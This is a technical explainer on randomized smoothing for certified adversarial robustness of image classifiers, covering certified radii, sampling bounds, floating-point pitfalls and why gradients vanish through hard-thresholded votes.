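# Why hard-thresholded randomized smoothing classifiers are non-differentiable, and what that means for gradient-based training and analysis

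## How randomized smoothing works, with hard votes and with soft scores

Randomized smoothing makes an existing classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. It treats the classifier as a black box, so it works even for neural networks too large for most other proof techniques.

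These changes are called adversarial perturbations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known example, in which a neural network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after noise too faint for a person to notice is added. Newer systems have the same weakness. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of models that match images with text, reports that imperceptible changes can make classification accuracy drop sharply or collapse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that stronger attacks have often broken published defenses. It counts randomized smoothing among the most promising directions but warns that it reduces accuracy. Unlike most defenses, randomized smoothing provides a certificate, which is a proof that, for one particular input, no perturbation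 below a stated size, from any attack, can change the answer.

Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. A perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the paper that gave the method its present form.

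### From a base classifier to a smoothed one

We start with two classes, "panda" and "not panda". An input x is a list of d numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. The base classifier is the model before smoothing. A hard base classifier f returns only a class label, with f(x) = 1 for "panda" and f(x) = 0 for "not panda".

Smoothing adds to x a noise vector ε, whose d entries are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed probability is the average verdict over all possible noise:

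p(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = P(f(x + ε) = 1)

The two expressions agree because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the fraction of the time it is 1. The smoothed label g(x) is 1 if p(x) is above one half and 0 if it is below.

For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, since that would mean integrating the network's output over a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers. In practice one draws n noise vectors and counts:

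p̂(x) = (1/n) · [f(x + ε₁) + f(x + ε₂) + … + f(x + εₙ)]

If the classifier labels 83,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "panda", the vote share p̂ is 0.83, and the probability p is very probably close to that. The vote share changes slightly with each new batch of noise, while p is fixed for a given input.

With many classes, f has one output per class: f_c(x) = 1 for the class c that the model picks and 0 for every other class. Mohapatra and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, describe this as hard-thresholding the model's vector of probabilities. Each class then has its own smoothed probability and its own vote share, and the smoothed label is the class with the largest smoothed probability:

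p_c(x) = E[f_c(x + ε)],  g(x) = the class c that maximizes p_c(x)

Most networks hold more information than the verdict. Before it settles on a label, a network computes a score u_c(x) for each class, and a final step known as softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

F_c(x) = exp(u_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(u_k(x))

A soft base classifier F returns these probabilities without thresholding them. We can smooth it in the same way, by averaging F_c(x + ε) over the noise. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) calls averaging these probabilities "soft smoothing" and averaging the 0/1 votes "hard smoothing".

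Hard and soft smoothing can pick different classes for the same picture. Suppose three noisy copies of a picture receive panda probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Hard smoothing turns these into votes of 1, 1 and 0, so "panda" wins with two thirds of the vote. Soft smoothing averages the probabilities to 0.37, so "panda" loses. The results differ because thresholding discards the margins, which were narrow in the two wins and wide in the loss.

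The first certified form of the method, by Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, averaged soft scores between 0 and 1 and picked the class with the highest average. Cohen and colleagues counted hard votes instead, and that became the usual choice for certificates. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attack and train a soft-smoothed classifier, then certify the hard-smoothed one. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, write the two versions as one construction, in which the last step of the network is either a softmax or a "hardmax" that gives 1 to the top score and 0 to the rest.

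### The certified radius

Let p_A be the smoothed probability of the winning class at x, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed label stays the same for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ gives the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below a given number. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, so the radius is large when the vote is lopsided and zero when it is tied.

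With two classes p_B equals 1 − p_A, and the symmetry of the bell curve makes Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) the same as −Φ⁻¹(p_A). The formula shrinks to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

At σ = 0.5, a class that wins 99% of the noisy copies has a radius of about 1.16.

The reason the formula contains a normal quantile is easiest to see when the base classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates the two classes. Whether a noisy copy crosses that boundary depends only on the component of the noise perpendicular to it, which is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ. An input at distance D from the boundary then has p_A = Φ(D/σ), and substituting this into the formula gives R = D. The appendix to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* shows that the certified radius in this case equals the true distance to the boundary. The theorem also holds for real networks, which have curved boundaries,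 because it assumes nothing about f beyond the two probabilities, but the true safe distance may then be larger than R.

The shorter formula also works with more than two classes if all the losing classes are treated as one. The resulting radius is still valid, because the runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p_A, but it can be smaller than the one the full formula gives. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, with the remaining 0.3 spread thinly over other classes, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the short one 0.13. Cohen and colleagues chose the short formula because, in their experiments, the votes that the top class lost usually went to a single runner-up. Delattre and colleagues point out that the full formula can certify an input even when p_A is below one half, where the short one can't, and that it helps most when σ is large and the votes scatter. However,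 the full formula requires bounding several probabilities at once and dividing the permitted risk of error among them, which is a disadvantage on a dataset with a thousand classes.

The noise level σ multiplies the radius, which is a reason to raise it, but heavy noise also obscures the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues labeled 67% of test images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

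### Sampling, bounding and abstaining

The formulas need p_A, and sampling only yields a vote share. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues closes the gap as follows.

1. Draw a small first sample, 100 noisy copies in their experiments, and note which class gets the most votes. This class is the candidate.
2. Draw a large fresh sample, 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
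3. From that count compute a lower bound on the candidate's smoothed probability, one that holds with probability at least 1 − α over the random draws. They set α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate together with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). If not, abstain.

The second sample must be drawn independently of the first. The class with the most votes in the first sample probably got slightly more than its expected share, so reusing those votes would bias the bound upward.

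Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a classical bound for coin-flip data. It is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability exactly α. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the bound is about 0.989, so the procedure reports a radius of 2.29σ instead of the 2.33σ that the raw vote share would give. If 50,400 copies vote for the candidate, it has a majority, but the bound is just under one half, so the procedure abstains. The chance that sampling error produces a false certificate is at most one in a thousand.

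Most of the samples are needed to certify large radii. If every copy votes the same way, the bound is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. A unanimous vote therefore certifies a radius of at most 1.5σ with 100 samples, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. The published results reflect this limit. At σ = 0.5 it is about 1.9, and the share of ImageNet test images that the procedure both classified correctly and certified fell from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0.

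Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Predicting only the label, without a radius, requires far fewer copies. A separate prediction procedure compares the counts of the top two classes and abstains when the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of the images. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use only 50 copies for the label and 1,950 for the certificate, but still regard 2,000 runs of the model per input as too many for most deployments.

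### Why training needs gradients

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are weak if the classifier handles noise poorly. An ordinary network hasn't been trained on heavily noised images, so its votes are spread across classes and the bound is seldom far above one half. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this dependence on the base classifier as one of the method's two main limitations. Lecuyer and colleagues found that training without the noise brought certified accuracy close to zero. The base classifier must therefore be trained with smoothing in mind, which for a neural network means using gradients.

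Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions of numbers, to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on known examples. The gradient shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. Moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss a little, and training repeats this step many thousands of times.

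Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward run and one backward sweep through the network. Estimating it by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take millions of runs for one step. By the chain rule, if the loss changes twice as fast as some intermediate quantity, and that quantity changes three times as fast as a weight, then the loss changes six times as fast as the weight. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back through the network one operation at a time, multiplying these local rates. It therefore relies on each operation having a local rate that carries information.

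Backpropagation can also continue past the weights to the input, where it shows which change to each pixel would raise the loss fastest. Most attacks with full access to a network work this way. The fast gradient sign method, which Anderson and colleagues describe as an early example, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign. So people who train a smoothed classifier and people who test it by attacking it would both like to backpropagate through the smoothing.

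A small shift of x shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, and the fraction of them that the base classifier labels panda changes only slightly. With Gaussian noise, p is a smooth function of x however jagged the base classifier is. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) build a certificate that takes the size of the gradient of p as one of its inputs. To estimate that gradient, they first consider backpropagating through the base function at each noisy copy and averaging the results. But they write that "this back-propagation method can not be used at all" for the standard hard version, because its base function takes only the values 0 and 1.

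*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training for larger certified radii, also states that the expected vote is differentiable in theory but that its sampled estimate, a sum of 0s and 1s, is not. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) calls the sampled version "practically a non-differentiable object". Automatic differentiation therefore cannot compute the expected vote's gradient from the sampled votes.

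## Which part is discontinuous: the base label, the exact probability, the vote share or the final label

Only some parts of a smoothed classifier are non-differentiable. The hard base classifier f(x), the exact smoothed probability p(x), the vote share p̂(x) and the smoothed label g(x) are all functions of the input x, but only p has a useful gradient, and only if the noise distribution is suitable.

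A function is continuous if a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the output. It is differentiable at a point if its graph also has a definite slope there, so that it looks like a straight line under enough magnification. Every differentiable function is continuous, but continuous functions can have corners where they are not differentiable, as the absolute value |x| does at zero.

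### One step, four functions

Let the input be a single number, and let f(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5, and we consider the input x = 0.25, half a standard deviation to the right of the boundary.

The base label f jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero at 0.25 and undefined at 0. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, point out that the winning class changes abruptly at a decision boundary, so a classifier can be continuous only if it is constant. When researchers call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that the scores from which it picks the label never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

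The exact probability p has no jump. A noisy copy x + ε gets the label 1 when ε ≥ −x, which happens with probability

p(x) = Φ(x/σ) = Φ(2x)

so p(0.25) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.691. The slope of Φ is the bell curve φ(u) = exp(−u²/2)/√(2π), and the chain rule gives

p′(x) = φ(x/σ)/σ, p′(0.25) = 0.352/0.5 ≈ 0.704

Moving x to the right by 0.01 raises the probability p by about 0.007. The slope of p is steepest at x = 0, where f jumps. At that point p is one half and its slope is 0.80.

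The vote share p̂ is computed from 100 noise values, drawn once and kept fixed while x moves. As x increases past −εᵢ, noisy copy i's vote switches from 0 to 1 and p̂ rises by 0.01. The graph of p̂ is therefore a staircase with 100 steps. Its slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. If the noise were redrawn at each evaluation, p̂ would not be a function of x, because its value at x = 0.25 would scatter around 0.691 with a standard deviation of 0.046.

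The spacing of the staircase's steps still reflects the slope of p. Near x = 0.25, the steps are 0.0142 units apart on average and each is 0.01 high, which gives a slope of 0.704. Comparing p̂ at 0.25 and 0.251 usually shows no difference, because the chance that a step falls between them is about 7%. The rise divided by the distance is therefore 0 in most samples and 10 in a few, and averages about 0.70. With 100,000 votes, the steps shrink to 0.00001 and there are about 70,000 per unit, so the staircase lies very close to p, but its slope between steps is still exactly zero.

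The smoothed label g is 1 when p(x) exceeds one half, which in this example means x > 0. It jumps at x = 0 even when p is exact. With many classes, g jumps where the two largest smoothed probabilities tie. A program that samples takes the majority from the estimate p̂, so its label flips near zero but not exactly there, typically within about 0.06 with 100 votes.

| Function | Value at x = 0.25 | Slope at x = 0.25 | Where it jumps |
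|---|---|---|---|
| Base label f | 1 | 0 | at 0 |
| Exact probability p | 0.691 | 0.704 | nowhere |
| Vote share p̂, 100 votes | usually between 0.60 and 0.78 | 0 | at 100 points, one for each noise draw |
| Smoothed label g | 1 | 0 | at 0 |

In this example f and g happen to jump in the same place, but they don't have to. Suppose instead that f is 1 only between −0.2 and 0.2, with the same noise. Even at the center of this strip, where p peaks at 0.31, most noisy copies land outside it. Since p never reaches one half, g is 0 everywhere, although f jumps twice.

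### Why Gaussian averaging removes the jump

Let μ be the density of the noise, the bell curve for Gaussian noise. The smoothed probability is an average of f weighted by μ:

p(x) = ∫ f(x + z) μ(z) dz

In this form x sits inside f, and differentiating with respect to x seems to require a derivative that f does not have. But the variable of integration can be changed to the noisy input itself, y = x + z:

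p(x) = ∫ f(y) μ(y − x) dy

Now f(y) does not depend on x. The labels form a fixed map, and moving x slides the bell curve across it, an operation called convolution. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) describe the same quantity by holding the noise distribution still, shifting the decision region by −x, and measuring how much of the noise falls inside it.

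Since x appears only in μ, only μ has to be differentiated:

p′(x) = −∫ f(y) μ′(y − x) dy

For the step function, the integral runs from 0 to infinity and equals μ(−x), the noise density at the boundary. At x = 0.25 this density is 0.704, which equals the slope found above.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove the general statement in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. Their Theorem 1 puts a condition on the noise alone. Take any partial derivative of μ, of any order, and integrate its absolute value over the whole space. If the result is finite every time, every function obtained by smoothing with μ is infinitely differentiable, and its i-th derivative is

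∇ⁱp(x) = ∫ f(y) (−1)ⁱ (∇ⁱμ)(y − x) dy

The base classifier f can be arbitrarily jagged, because its values stay between 0 and 1 and so can't make a finite integral infinite. Gaussian noise meets the condition because each derivative of the Gaussian density is a polynomial times that density, whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial grows.

Theorem 2 proves the stronger result that, for Gaussian noise, the Taylor series of p around any point converges to p everywhere. The proof bounds the k-th term, which contains a k-th derivative of the density divided by k!. These derivatives grow with k, but k! grows faster, so the terms eventually shrink at any distance from the expansion point.

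In the step example, we can estimate p(0), which is exactly 0.5, from the value and derivatives of p at 0.25. The value and slope alone give 0.515. Adding the second derivative gives 0.493, the third 0.499 and the fourth 0.5002. This fails for f, whose derivatives at 0.25 are all zero. Its Taylor series there is the constant 1, which is wrong for every negative x.

It also follows that p can't be flat over any region, however small, unless it is constant everywhere. Its gradient can be exactly zero at special points, such as the peak in the strip example. The slope can also be tiny elsewhere. At x = 2.5, five standard deviations from the boundary, it is about 0.000003, and a sample of 100,000 votes would nearly always be unanimous.

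The slope of p also has an upper limit, which Levine and colleagues give as φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ at a point where the value of p is known. At σ = 0.5 this is never more than 0.80, whatever the base classifier. Equivalently, Φ⁻¹(p) is Lipschitz and changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. For the step function, it changes at this maximum rate everywhere, since Φ⁻¹(p(x)) = 2x has slope 2 = 1/σ. The certified radius follows from this limit. At x = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.5, and it can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it needs a distance of at least 0.25 to reach zero, where the vote is tied.

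### Noise that is not Gaussian

The smoothness of p comes from the noise, so p can be less smooth under a different noise distribution. Laplace noise has a density that falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. In the step example, the slope of p equals the noise density at the boundary, so with Laplace noise p has a continuous slope everywhere. But the slope has a corner at x = 0, where the density peaks, so p has no second derivative there.

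Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between −λ and λ, gives even less. For λ = 1 the step function becomes

p(x) = (x + 1)/2 for x between −1 and 1, with p = 0 below and p = 1 above

At x = 0.25 this is 0.625, with a slope of 0.5. The function is continuous, with corners at −1 and 1. Beyond them the true slope is exactly zero over a whole region, which cannot happen with Gaussian noise.

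The corners have a simple origin. For any one-dimensional f, sliding the uniform window to the right brings in new inputs at one end and drops old ones at the other. The slope is therefore

p′(x) = (f(x + λ) − f(x − λ)) / (2λ)

wherever f is not jumping at either end. Averaging has moved the jumps of f into the slope of p, and a base classifier with many jumps produces many corners.

Differentiability matters for computing gradients, but a certificate needs only a limit on how fast p can change. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) restates an earlier theorem that uniform smoothing makes p Lipschitz with constant 1/(2λ) in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. That bound is enough to prove a radius even where p has corners. For ℓ1 perturbations, uniform noise even certifies more than the smoother Laplace noise. Yang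 and colleagues certified 25% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ1 radius of 4 with uniform noise, against 14% with Laplace noise.

If the noise has finitely many possible values, the exact probability p can be discontinuous. In the step example, let ε be −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Then p is 0 for x < −0.5, 1/2 for −0.5 ≤ x < 0.5, and 1 for x ≥ 0.5, with no sampling error involved. The vote share p̂ is also an example, because once the 100 noise draws are fixed, p̂ is the exact smoothed probability for noise that takes each of those 100 values with probability 1/100.

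Levine and Feizi nevertheless use finitely many noise outcomes deliberately, so that a program can go through them all and compute p exactly. They replace added noise with a random split of each pixel's range, which runs from 0 to 1. For each pixel, the method draws a split point uniformly between 0 and 2λ. With λ at least one half, this cuts the range into at most two parts, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. Two images receive different noisy versions only if, for some pixel, the split point falls between their two values. For one pixel, the probability of this is the distance between the values divided by 2λ. Summing over the pixels shows that the probability of different noisy versions is at most the ℓ1 distance divided by 2λ, which is the Lipschitz bound again.

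The proof doesn't need the split points of different pixels to be independent, so a single random choice can determine all of them. Levine and Feizi allow split points only halfway between neighboring brightness levels, which makes the number of possible outcomes finite. With pixel values in steps of 1/255 and λ = 0.5, there are 255 outcomes to check. Raising one pixel by one level changes the noisy image in exactly one of them, so p changes by at most 1/255, which satisfies the bound.

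This version of the theorem covers only inputs that lie on the grid of brightness levels. If a pixel could move continuously from level 100 to level 101, p would stay constant until the halfway point, where it could jump by 1/255. Two inputs just either side of that point would then violate the Lipschitz bound. Levine and Feizi consider the restriction mild because an image file can store only grid values, and an adversarial image must also be a valid image. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) uses the same technique, with the same restriction, for distances built from fractional powers of the pixel changes. The derivative has no meaning on a grid because there are no arbitrarily small moves, so the useful property is a limit on how much p changes from one grid point to another.

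### Finite-precision arithmetic

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, about seven in the common single-precision format, and round after each operation, so strictly speaking every function they compute is a step function. Even Φ(2x), evaluated in single precision near x = 0.25, changes in steps of about 0.00000006.

Such steps are usually harmless, but they can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied networks that get their certificates from Lipschitz scores, without smoothing. A network run in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. In three ordinarily trained image models, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths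 or less. An attacker who controls the weights can cause false certificates at much larger radii. Murray magnified the rounding errors in a model that recognizes handwritten digits by inflating its internal values, and this barely changed its accuracy. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius of 0.3, but for 24 of those, a search found an image within that radius that the model labeled differently.

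*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that randomized smoothing can fail by much more, using a one-line base classifier. The classifier takes a number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the result always equals x, so both f and p are 1 everywhere. Floating-point arithmetic can lose the last digits of x, so the test can fail. If x was made by adding noise to 210/255, those digits are already gone, and the test almost always succeeds. The classifier thus detects whether the noisy number came from 210/255.

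With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, practically all noisy copies of 210/255 receive the label 1, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, which is false because 0 is only 0.82 away and has a different smoothed label. Voráček and Hein used a simple, conservative bound on the vote share. The usual Clopper-Pearson bound would give a false radius of 1.9.

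The certificate relies on the fact that a noisy input that came from x could also have come from a nearby x′ with a similar probability, so votes collected at x carry information about x′. Floating-point addition breaks this, because x plus noise can reach only some of the representable numbers, and which ones depends on x. The effect on a single pixel is slight. Voráček and Hein found that, for most brightness values, they could pick another value at most two levels away such that a noisy copy of the original value has less than a 99% chance of being reachable from the other value. But each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. If half of them each have a 99% chance, the chance that the whole noisy image is reachable from both originals is about two in ten million.

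They built classifiers that exploit this. In one experiment they raised 512 randomly chosen pixel values in each CIFAR-10 test image by one brightness level, an ℓ2 distance below 0.09. The smoothed probability fell from nearly 1 to at most 0.2, even though the standard procedure had certified a radius of 3.8 around the original image. This does not contradict the theorems on Gaussian smoothing, because the program was estimating a different function, in which the noisy inputs did not follow the Gaussian distribution that the theorems assume.

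The fix is to round the noisy image to whole brightness levels before passing it to the base classifier. The program draws the rounded levels directly, using random integers and a table of probabilities computed to high precision, rather than adding noise to a stored number. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorems apply to the combination. The exact p is again infinitely differentiable, even though each noisy pixel can take only finitely many values. This is because the probability of each level is an area under a bell curve centered at x, which varies smoothly as x moves. In the example with noise of −0.5 or 0.5, by contrast, the probabilities stay fixed while the outcomes move with x, so p jumps.

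On the one-line classifier, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, below 0.82. For ordinary networks, it changes almost nothing. With a standard CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, both procedures certified 33.8% of test images at radius 1. The original procedure took 9.82 seconds per image. The repaired one took 9.87 seconds when the program reused the same noise for all images, and 31.7 seconds when it did not. Voráček and Hein found no substantial false certificates for the ordinary networks they tested, but did not prove that none exist. They worry mostly about a dishonest supplier who builds a model to pass a certification test.

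### Which claims of non-differentiability are correct

Papers that call randomized smoothing non-differentiable refer to different functions. Levine and colleagues mean the hard base classifier, and Zhai and colleagues mean the vote share. The claim is correct for both, whatever the noise. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* attributes the non-differentiability to sampling, but the function it defines at that point is the winning label. That label would still jump if the probabilities were exact, so better sampling could not make it differentiable. For the exact probability p, the claim is false under Gaussian noise and any other noise that meets the condition of Theorem 1. It is also false under Laplace noise, which fails that condition but still makes p differentiable everywhere.

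The jump in the final label is not a serious obstacle, because attacks and training losses can use p(x), the probability of the correct class, instead of the label. A common loss is −log p(x). In the step example at x = 0.25, with 1 as the correct label, this loss is 0.369 and its slope is −1.02, so moving x away from the boundary lowers it. The same loss computed from 100 fixed votes has a slope of zero. These slopes are with respect to the input. Training changes the weights, and therefore f itself, so it needs a separate argument.

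## Why backpropagation returns zero when the true gradient is not zero

The vote share is an average, so its gradient is the average of the individual votes' gradients. As the number of votes grows, this average approaches the expected gradient, E[∇f(x + ε)]. The argument for backpropagating through the votes wrongly assumes that this equals ∇E[f(x + ε)], the gradient of p. The two can differ because the hard threshold makes f discontinuous.

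For hard votes, the error is assuming that the expected gradient equals the gradient of the expectation. In the step example at x = 0.25, the expected gradient is 0, but the gradient of the expectation is 0.704. Averaging the sampled gradients is still a valid way to estimate the expected gradient. A vote lacks a derivative only if its noisy copy lands exactly on the decision boundary, which has probability zero with Gaussian noise and an ordinary boundary. Everywhere else the vote's gradient is zero, so the sample average and the expected gradient are both zero.

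The pathwise estimator backpropagates at each noisy copy and averages the results. For hard votes, it estimates E[∇f(x + ε)] exactly, but this differs from the true gradient, ∇E[f(x + ε)].

### How the exchange of derivative and expectation fails

A derivative is the limit of a rise divided by a distance h, as h shrinks to zero. For a single vote in the step example, that ratio is

(f(x + h + ε) − f(x + ε)) / h

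This ratio is zero for most noise values and very large for a few. As h shrinks, the large ratios become larger and rarer, and the average tends to the true slope. If we instead shrink h for each fixed noise value before averaging, the ratio eventually becomes zero for every value except the one that puts the copy exactly on the boundary. The average is then zero, because taking the limit first discards the rare, large ratios that made up the whole average.

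This can't happen if f is Lipschitz with constant L, because the ratio then never exceeds L in absolute value. As an event becomes rarer, its contribution to the average must shrink too, so differentiating before averaging gives the same result as differentiating after.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) states conditions of this kind for robot control, where physical contact makes outcomes jump. It assumes Gaussian noise, a continuously differentiable control policy, and costs and dynamics that grow no faster than a polynomial. Lemma 3.1 proves that the estimator built from function values and noise vectors is then correct on average, even if the costs or dynamics jump. For the pathwise estimator, Lemma 3.2 also requires locally Lipschitz dynamics (Lipschitz near every point, with a constant that may vary) and continuously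 differentiable costs. A hard classifier meets the growth condition because its outputs are 0 or 1, but it isn't locally Lipschitz at its decision boundary.

The Lipschitz condition allows corners. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. At zero, a ReLU's slope changes abruptly but its value doesn't jump, so the pathwise estimator remains correct. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022) gives the same condition but explains "locally Lipschitz" as "continuous", which is slightly too weak. The Cantor function climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its sampled gradients would all be zero. Commonly used network layers don't behave like this, so in practice the problem is jumps. A steep but continuous output satisfies the condition,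 though estimating its gradient takes many samples.

Suh and colleagues use the step function as their counterexample. Every sampled gradient is zero, while the true slope is positive everywhere. They also point out that the sample variance is zero. High variance normally warns that an estimate is unreliable, but here the samples agree exactly on the wrong value, so drawing more of them would not reveal the error.

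Some earlier methods combine the pathwise estimator with the estimator based on function values, and give more weight to whichever has the lower measured variance. On the step function, such a rule would put all the weight on the pathwise estimator, which has zero variance but gives the wrong gradient. Suh and colleagues found that choosing by variance alone can be highly inaccurate near discontinuities, and their own combined estimator adds a constraint on accuracy.

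The same failure affects a formula in the smoothing literature. Levine and colleagues, drawing on Salman and colleagues, write the gradient of p in two ways:

∇p(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)] = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

They allow f to take any value between 0 and 1. For a hard f, the first equality is false, but the second expression, the Stein form, still equals ∇p(x). In the step example at x = 0.25, E[∇f(x + ε)] is 0. The average of ε f(x + ε) is 0.176, and dividing it by σ² = 0.25 gives the true slope, 0.704.

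Backpropagation does not work for a hard f because the value of f jumps. Levine and colleagues are right to reject it, but non-differentiability is an incomplete reason, because a ReLU network is also non-differentiable and the pathwise estimator works for it.

### What PyTorch and JAX return

PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains how the automatic differentiation library picks a gradient for functions that are not differentiable everywhere. The first rule is to use the ordinary derivative wherever one exists. A step function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. PyTorch therefore correctly returns zero for the derivative of one vote away from the jump. The error comes from using that zero as an estimate of the slope of p.

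*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, expresses every comparison, such as "greater than", through step functions, and calls their derivatives "uninformative" because they block backpropagation. PyTorch's table of derivative formulas assigns an all-zero gradient to rounding up, rounding down, and comparisons that overwrite their input. *Higher-order derivatives*, a page in JAX's documentation, shows a gradient of 0.0 for a function that rounds 3.2 to 3.0. JAX's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains why gradients are zero for functions based on the order of their inputs.

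A hard classifier usually picks its label with argmax, which returns the position of the largest score. PyTorch provides no derivative for argmax, rather than a derivative of zero. A reply in the forum thread *How to know if specific function is differential or not?* shows that PyTorch records how to differentiate a sum, but the record for argmax is "None". In another thread, *AUTOGRAD for the argmax function*, a user converted the labels to floating-point numbers and switched on gradient tracking, after which PyTorch did show a record. But tracking that starts at the labels can't reach the scores that produced them. A reply in that thread explains that PyTorch doesn't implement a gradient for argmax because it would be zero almost everywhere and therefore useless for optimization.

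An ordinary "if" statement also disconnects the output from the scores in backpropagation. PyTorch records the operations a program actually performs, which its documentation summarizes as "what you run is what you differentiate". If the program tests whether the panda score is highest and then stores the constant 1, PyTorch records the constant but not the test.

If the loss consists only of votes obtained through argmax, PyTorch stops with an error because no recorded path leads back to the weights. If the loss also contains an ordinary differentiable term, the program runs without an error, but the votes contribute nothing to the gradient, so training uses only the other term.

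*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) notes that thresholding, Boolean logic, indexing and sorting still give zero or undefined gradients in JAX and PyTorch, and provides smooth substitutes for both libraries. A substitute changes the function the program computes, so its gradient is the gradient of a different p.

### The missing term in one dimension

The exact error of the pathwise estimator can be calculated. Suppose f is smooth except for one jump, at the point b, where its value goes from f(b−) just to the left to f(b+) just to the right. As shown earlier, the slope of the smoothed function is

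p′(x) = −∫ f(y) μ′(y − x) dy

where μ is the noise density. We split the integral at b and integrate each half by parts, which moves the derivative from μ back to f. Each half also leaves a term at its endpoint b. The left half leaves −f(b−) μ(b − x), and the right half leaves f(b+) μ(b − x). The total is

p′(x) = E[f′(x + ε)] + (f(b+) − f(b−)) · μ(b − x)

The pathwise estimator computes the expectation but omits the boundary term, which is the height of the jump times the noise density at the jump. If f has several jumps, each adds its own term. If f has only corners, f(b+) equals f(b−) and the boundary term is zero, so ReLU units cause no error.

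For a hard classifier f′ is zero, so the boundary term is the entire gradient. In the step example the jump has height 1, so the boundary term is the noise density at the boundary. If f is 1 only on the strip from −0.2 to 0.2, the upward jump at −0.2 adds to the gradient and the downward jump at 0.2 subtracts from it. These contributions cancel at x = 0, where p peaks. At x = 0.1, with σ = 0.5, they are 0.666 and −0.782, so the slope is −0.116 and moving right lowers p.

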